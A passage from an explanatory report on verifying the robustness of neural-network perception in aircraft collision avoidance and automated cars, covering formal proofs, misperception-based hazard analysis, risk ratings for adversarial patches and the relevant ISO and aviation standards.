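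Another encounter shows a different limit of local robustness. Shortly before the near collision, the command switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn, just as the measured direction to the other aircraft jumped from −180° to 180°. Both values mean that the other aircraft is directly behind. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision. A proof for small changes around either value would have missed it, because the two values are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

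Random testing would rarely have found such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. Most involved a slow protected aircraft and a very fast intruder. The system may still prevent many more collisions than it causes, but Bak and Tran object that comparing only the totals hides encounters that would have been safe without it.

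They proved that, under their assumptions, no near collision can occur if the protected aircraft flies at 305 to 366 m/s and the system rounds its inputs. The proof took 32 minutes. When they included slightly lower speeds, they found another counterexample, at 294 m/s. The networks are an early prototype, so these results don't show how a deployed collision-avoidance system would behave.

### Using the bounds in a safety argument

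A proof for one image rules out every attack within the stated limit, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. A counterexample gives developers a specific weakness to fix. But the proof does not cover larger changes, and the camera's image a second later usually differs from the original by more than the limit, as does an image with a patch or a new shadow.

If 20 images sampled at random from a collection are all proved robust, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the collection is robust. When some images are neither proved robust nor shown to be vulnerable, the vulnerable share is known only as a range. For the Airbus classifier, noise of up to 0.05 can change the label of at least 30% and at most 79% of the images in the table. Such a range could represent an attacker in a probabilistic model like the one for taxiing.

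Verification researchers can better answer the objection that local proofs ignore the rest of the system by deriving the network's requirements from the system's. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* for an overhead camera that estimates the pose of a parked aircraft from 23 keypoints. They set a limit on the pose error, calculated how strongly each keypoint affects the pose, and divided the permitted error among the keypoints. The verifier then has to prove only that each keypoint's error stays within its share.

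They also replaced the usual noise limit with all mixtures of an original image and several altered versions, such as a darker or blurred one. These mixtures represent changes in brightness exactly, but they model a moving shadow less well, because a mixture of two images has two faint shadows instead of one shadow at a position between them.

Dividing the permitted error among the keypoints makes the test stricter than necessary. Suppose the limit is 1 metre and moving either of two keypoints one pixel to the right changes the estimated position by 0.1 metres. If the error is divided equally, each keypoint may move by 5 pixels. If one moves by 8 pixels and the other by 1, the position is off by only 0.9 metres, but the test fails. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, instead verify all keypoints together against a joint limit, and report that this still works with strict limits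 for which separate checks fail.

Bounds on a network can also be used in a closed-loop proof. In a 2019 analysis described by Bak and Tran, Julian and Kochenderfer studied a simpler collision-avoidance system. They divided the possible encounters into 74 million cells, used a verifier to find every command the networks could give in each cell, and followed all the resulting movements. This proved the system safe for one fixed pair of speeds. The method can account for sensor errors and slow pilots, but it needed 227 hours of processor time.

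For landing, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) gives bounds on the position error that a consistency check between keypoints could miss. At 1 km from the runway, the bound on the distance error falls from over 400 metres with 4 keypoints to about 32 metres with 20. The landing system that Shoouri and colleagues simulated could tolerate an error of 15%, or 150 metres at that distance, so 4 keypoints would not be enough.

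These bounds cover cases in which one or two keypoints are badly wrong, and they depend on knowing how often that happens. If a perturbation shifts all the keypoints to fit a false position, the consistency check cannot detect it and the bounds do not apply. A proof that no permitted perturbation moves any keypoint far would rule out this case too, but such proofs have so far been possible only for perturbations much smaller than an attacker would use.

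## From hazard analysis to a robustness requirement

A robustness proof depends on the maximum perturbation size and on which outputs count as acceptable. In the aircraft studies, both often reflected what a verifier could handle. A safety engineer instead starts with the accidents the vehicle must avoid and works back to the errors the network must not make.

Turning a hazard into a requirement is easy for a simple machine. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must never collide with a person. Its laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot has to stop if that distance approaches its braking distance. The same rule would make a car's emergency brake almost unusable. The brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle,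 and a laser distance doesn't distinguish the two. A camera image contains the necessary information, but nobody can write down which pixel values mean "pedestrian". The requirement therefore has to limit the errors of the network that interprets the image.

### From a hazard to a misperception pattern

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to use. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that published safety cases for automated driving make claims about crashes and about neural networks without connecting the two. One template includes a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it does not explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

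Salay and colleagues start with a situation in which a wrong move leads to a crash, such as a car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The hazardous behaviour is to start turning when the other vehicle is too close to stop. The engineer then works out which sequences of perception errors would cause this behaviour, such as missing the oncoming vehicle for several frames or repeatedly misjudging its position. These sequences make up the misperception pattern. The pattern excludes all other errors because they are harmless in this situation.

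If *S* is the situation and *M* the pattern, the probability of a crash from this cause is

$$P(S)\times P(M\mid S)\times P(\text{crash}\mid S,M).$$

Each factor needs different evidence. Traffic data show how often the situation occurs. Simulations with deliberately inserted errors show how often the pattern ends in a crash. Only the middle factor depends on the network, so developers have to remeasure only that factor after retraining.

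The engineer adds up these products across all hazards and compares the total with the maximum rate of crashes from perception errors allowed for the whole vehicle. Salay and colleagues treat this limit as a risk budget, so one hazard can take a larger share if another takes less.

The argument fails if the engineer has overlooked a hazard or a pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest checking the patterns by simulating many random drives and confirming that every crash contains one of them. To check the hazards, they suggest using a US classification of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. They acknowledge that the classification describes crashes by human drivers. Human drivers don't brake for a stop sign shown on a billboard for an eighth of a second, so the share of hazards it misses for a self-driving car may be larger than 0.6%.

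The frequency of a pattern also depends on conditions such as rain, low sun or an unusual paint colour. If the conditions *c*<sub>j</sub> don't overlap and together cover every case, then

$$P(M\mid S)=\sum_j P(M\mid S,c_j)\;P(c_j\mid S).$$

The last step links the pattern, which spans many frames, to the error rate in single frames. The link depends on what causes the errors. Salay and colleagues consider position errors caused by rain independent from frame to frame. But if the oncoming car's surface reflects badly, the error recurs in every frame.

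### A detector tested against one hazard

Salay and colleagues applied the method to PointPillars, a lidar detector, in a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The hazardous behaviour is an interruption in braking, and in the worst case they found, an interruption of 0.48 seconds (five frames at ten frames per second) is enough to cause a crash. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive missed frames, so they set the pattern at 14 or more misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

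They measured how often the detector missed the car directly ahead, ignoring its errors on other objects. To allow for the limited number of images, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for each miss rate.

| Scene | Test images | Car ahead missed | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

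When scenes are weighted by how often they occur, the pattern appears in at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that every such pattern ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped car at every intersection, once every 500 metres. Their final bound is 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per frame, or one crash every 5,000 km. This is an upper limit based on cautious assumptions, not an estimate of the real rate, but it is far too high to show that the car is safe.

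Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound because there were only 67 crowded images, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. If there were as many crowded images as ordinary ones and the measured miss rate stayed the same, the whole bound would fall to about a ninth of its current value. Here, collecting more test data would help the safety case more than improving the detector would.

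The calculation treats misses as independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were so unusual that the detector never found it, the average miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the pattern would occur on at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound. A car with an effective adversarial patch would be such a case.

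The figure of 14 misses also seems to assume that the tracker has already found the stopped car. In the same source's braking figures, the approach begins at 34.7 metres and an emergency stop from 40 km/h takes 21.6 metres, which leaves 13.1 metres to spare. If the tracker has not found the car by the start of the approach, 12 more missed frames use up that distance. A patch that works from the moment the car comes into view could therefore cause a crash with fewer misses than the pattern requires.

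### Half the frames missed

An example shows how much the order of the errors matters. A car travelling at 50 km/h comes within sight of a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 23 metres to stop. That leaves 37 metres, which the car covers in 2.7 seconds while the camera takes 53 frames at 20 a second. The tracker needs four consecutive detections, so the hazardous pattern is any sequence of 53 frames without four detections in a row.

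Suppose that the detector misses half of the frames:

| Order of the misses | Chance of the hazardous pattern |
|---|---|
| Detections and misses alternate | 100% |
| Each frame is independent | about 15% |
| All the misses come first | 0% |

In the last case, the tracker finds the vehicle at about 38 metres, with 15 metres to spare. If all the misses come at the end instead, it finds the vehicle within 0.2 seconds but must then keep it through 27 missed frames. A tracker that deletes objects after 60 such frames would keep the vehicle, but one that deletes them after 6 would not.

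The figure for independent misses comes from a short recursion. Let *m* be the chance of missing a frame and *u*<sub>n</sub> the chance that *n* frames contain no run of four detections. The first such run can end at frame *n* only if the last five frames are a miss followed by four detections, and the frames before them contain no run. Therefore

$$u_n = u_{n-1} - m(1-m)^4\,u_{n-5},$$

starting from *u*<sub>0</sub> = *u*<sub>1</sub> = *u*<sub>2</sub> = *u*<sub>3</sub> = 1 and *u*<sub>4</sub> = 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>4</sup>. After 53 frames, the results are:

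| Frames missed | Chance of the hazardous pattern |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 30% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 1 in 85,000 |
| 10% | 1 in a billion |

A detector that misses 20% of frames may not be safe enough, even if that average seems more than adequate for a hazard analysis that allows the pattern of missed frames on 1 in 10,000 approaches. The detector could be missing one vehicle in five in every frame and always finding the rest. The car would then fail to stop in time on one approach in five.

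The requirement should therefore apply to whole approaches. In this example, on all but 1 in 10,000 approaches, the detector must produce four consecutive detections before the vehicle is 23 metres away, the near end of the system-critical range. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the requirement, testers would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

A robustness requirement specifies the perturbations under which a safety requirement must hold. For weather, it could name the densest fog in the operational design domain. For an attack, it could name the largest patch allowed on the back of a stationary vehicle and whether the attacker knows the network's weights. Epsilon, the limit on how much each pixel can change, would matter only if the hazard analysis had also identified a way for someone to alter the camera image inside the car's system.

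The later the detections come, the more severe the crash. The car hits the vehicle at about 10 km/h if the fourth consecutive detection comes one frame too late, and at about 33 km/h if it comes ten frames too late. For simplicity, Salay and colleagues count every crash as equally severe, but they suggest a parallel argument for each level of severity where the difference matters.

For a taxiing aircraft, the Markov chain that Păsăreanu and colleagues built serves the same purpose as the recursion.

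### Rating accidents and attacks

An engineer with many hazards to cover can't do such a calculation for each one, and usually starts with a rough rating. Car makers rate accidents and attacks in separate analyses. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes that they carry out both analyses on the same description of the system and compare the results.

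ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions of a car's electronics, provides the hazard analysis for accidents. It rates each hazard by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still prevent harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D imposes the strictest development requirements. The highest rating on all three scales gives D. Each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, and hazards below A require only ordinary quality management.

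ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on vehicle cybersecurity, sets out the analysis for attacks. The analysis starts with what an attacker might want to corrupt, such as the sensor data or the list of detected objects. It then rates each threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is. The outcome is a risk level and a decision to reduce or accept the risk.

Pavlitska and colleagues applied both analyses to camera-based perception in cars at Level 3 or above. They considered five weaknesses of neural networks, of which a lack of robustness is one. These are some of their ratings for attacks:

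| Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road | Medium, because the attacker has to get close | High |
| A crafted object in the scene corrupts the sensor data | Medium, because it takes physical access | High |
| Someone adds manipulated images to the training data | High | High |
| An object with an impossible shape misleads the car | Low, because a monitor can detect it | Medium |

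Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and not based on incident data. The rating for the sticker seems to be based only on whether the attacker can get near the vehicle. The attacker also needs a pattern that works on an unknown network and hides the vehicle long enough to prevent tracking. Printed patches have worked poorly on production cars, which suggests a lower feasibility. A projected pedestrian needs no such pattern, so its feasibility should be higher. Separate ratings for these attacks would be more useful than one rating for the network's lack of robustness.

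Running both analyses avoids a mistake that an engineer could make by relying on either one alone. Hardly any cars encounter a sign with an adversarial patch. If an engineer therefore gave that situation the lowest of the four exposure ratings rather than the highest, the hazard would drop from level D to level A. The low rating is accurate for ordinary traffic, but feasibility is the better measure for an attack.

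Pavlitska and colleagues nevertheless include crafted adversarial inputs in the accident analysis too. It would be clearer to include only natural perturbations, such as dirt or shadows, that trigger the same weakness, and leave the crafted ones to the threat analysis. Both analyses could then require changes to the same network. Their conclusions might also differ, as they do for implausible objects, which Pavlitska and colleagues consider a minor safety problem but a more serious security problem.

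### Attack success as a failure rate

In 2023, researchers claimed that image classifiers fail many orders of magnitude more often than safety-critical systems are allowed to, even with defences against adversarial examples. They attacked classifiers, measured how often the attacks succeeded and compared the results with limits from safety standards.

This compares two different kinds of rate. Attack success is a conditional rate, the share of errors given that an attack is under way. A limit on failures applies to all of a vehicle's operation, so it also depends on how often the condition occurs. Some invented figures for the stationary vehicle show the difference:

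| Condition | Share of approaches | Hazardous pattern in that condition | Hazards per billion approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 98% | 1 in 10 million | 98 |
| Fog | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Patch on the vehicle | 1 in 10 million | 80% | 80 |

The patch almost always works, but it causes less than 4% of the hazards. A developer who wanted to reduce the total number of hazards would first improve the detector's performance in fog.

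The comparison made in 2023 has two further problems. It counted every misread image as a failure, although a hazard usually requires a sequence of errors. It also measured failures per second of computing time, so the same network appears less safe on a faster computer because it misreads more images per second. In a car, the camera determines how many images arrive per second, regardless of the computer's speed.

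Even without an attack, a network that misclassifies 1% of images makes 720 errors an hour at 20 images a second. A system with 720 dangerous failures an hour would be unacceptable, so a safety argument has to show that almost all of these errors are harmless or caught by other components. The claim is therefore right about the classifier alone.

The strongest reply to the objection about conditional rates is that an attacker can make the condition occur at will. The last row of the table represents 100 approaches in a billion. If someone put a patch on a parked van, all 100 could take place on one street in one afternoon. The average over the billion approaches would still be correct, but 80 of the 100 cars on that street would fail to detect the van in time. An attacker could also wait for one particular car. The frequency of such attacks can't be estimated reliably from past data, because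 an attack that nobody has tried can become common once someone publishes the instructions.

For attacks, the conditional rate is therefore the right figure, provided that testers measure the hazardous pattern over whole approaches and assume an attacker with realistic means. A limit of one in a billion makes no sense for this rate, because no detector could meet it against an attacker who can cover the whole van with a cloth. Instead of limiting a failure rate, a developer can set either of two requirements that testers can check: the attack must be at least as difficult as simpler ways of causing the same crash, or the car must slow down when its sensors disagree.

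### What the standards require

The standards for road vehicles also separate accidents from attacks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by faults, such as a network that misses pedestrians in low sun. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not cybersecurity threats or deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

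ISO 21448 covers a road stain that happens to mislead lane centring, but probably not an identical stain painted for that purpose, although the network makes the same error. The painted stain belongs in the threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises that standard as covering threat analysis, security goals and verification throughout the vehicle's life. The standard specifies a process but doesn't set the size of patch a detector has to withstand.

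*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it lists robustness among the safety-related properties of a model and recommends robustness testing, redundancy and more varied training data. But according to its introduction, it can't set detailed requirements for products because AI has too many applications and is changing too quickly, so each developer has to make the safety argument for its own system.

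It also leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources from which developers should derive the AI requirements, including the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs and any weaknesses discovered in operation. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the network, which is not the case for Level 3 systems. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also notes that the specification presupposes requirements for the whole system. Salay and colleagues' method is one way to supply this missing step.

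Other standards address robustness more directly. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, names adversarial vulnerability and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 24029-2, a general standard from 2023 on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. These methods can show whether a network meets a given limit, but the limit still has to come from a hazard analysis.

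ISO is revising most of the road standards. A working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 has been under study since 3 July 2026, and its listed scope still excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, after abandoning two earlier projects to replace it. On 7 October 2026, it registered the first part of a new series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*. That part will define terms and concepts, so any robustness requirements would have to come in later parts. The German standards body DIN lists a technical report, begun in June 2026, on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to practical cases.

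ISO has a draft to replace ISO/TS 5083, its 2025 specification on the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 driving, and the draft's scope includes cybersecurity considerations.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance that includes an objective for developers to verify that a trained model is robust in adverse conditions. A separate objective covers information security, including threats specific to machine learning. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Whatever process developers follow, they need to analyze the specific aircraft and its approach to determine how much position error the landing system can tolerate at each distance.

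### Attributing a crash to an attack

Incident data could replace some of the guesswork in these ratings, but an adversarial example is hard to recognise after a crash. The dangerous reactions of the Teslas and the Camry all occurred in researchers' tests, which show that such reactions are possible but not how often they happen in traffic.

American rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that this pushes operators to keep detailed logs. A log of detected objects could show that the car failed to detect a lorry, but it would look the same whether the cause was a patch, glare or an ordinary mistake by the network. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the original camera images and, ideally, the object itself. They could then cover the suspicious pattern in the images and run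 the network again, as Chakraborty and Bansal did with the misleading runway marking.

Even then, a pattern that changes the output could be an ordinary advertisement. Proving an attack would require evidence that someone had designed the pattern to change the output. A phantom on a billboard is even harder to trace because it disappears within a fraction of a second, and an investigator who found no fault in the car might record the event as unexplained braking.

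If crash records contained few or no confirmed attacks, that would be weak evidence that attacks don't happen. Crash records are more useful for studying natural perturbations such as fog, low sun and worn markings, because these affect many vehicles and investigators can compare crash rates in those conditions with rates on clear days.
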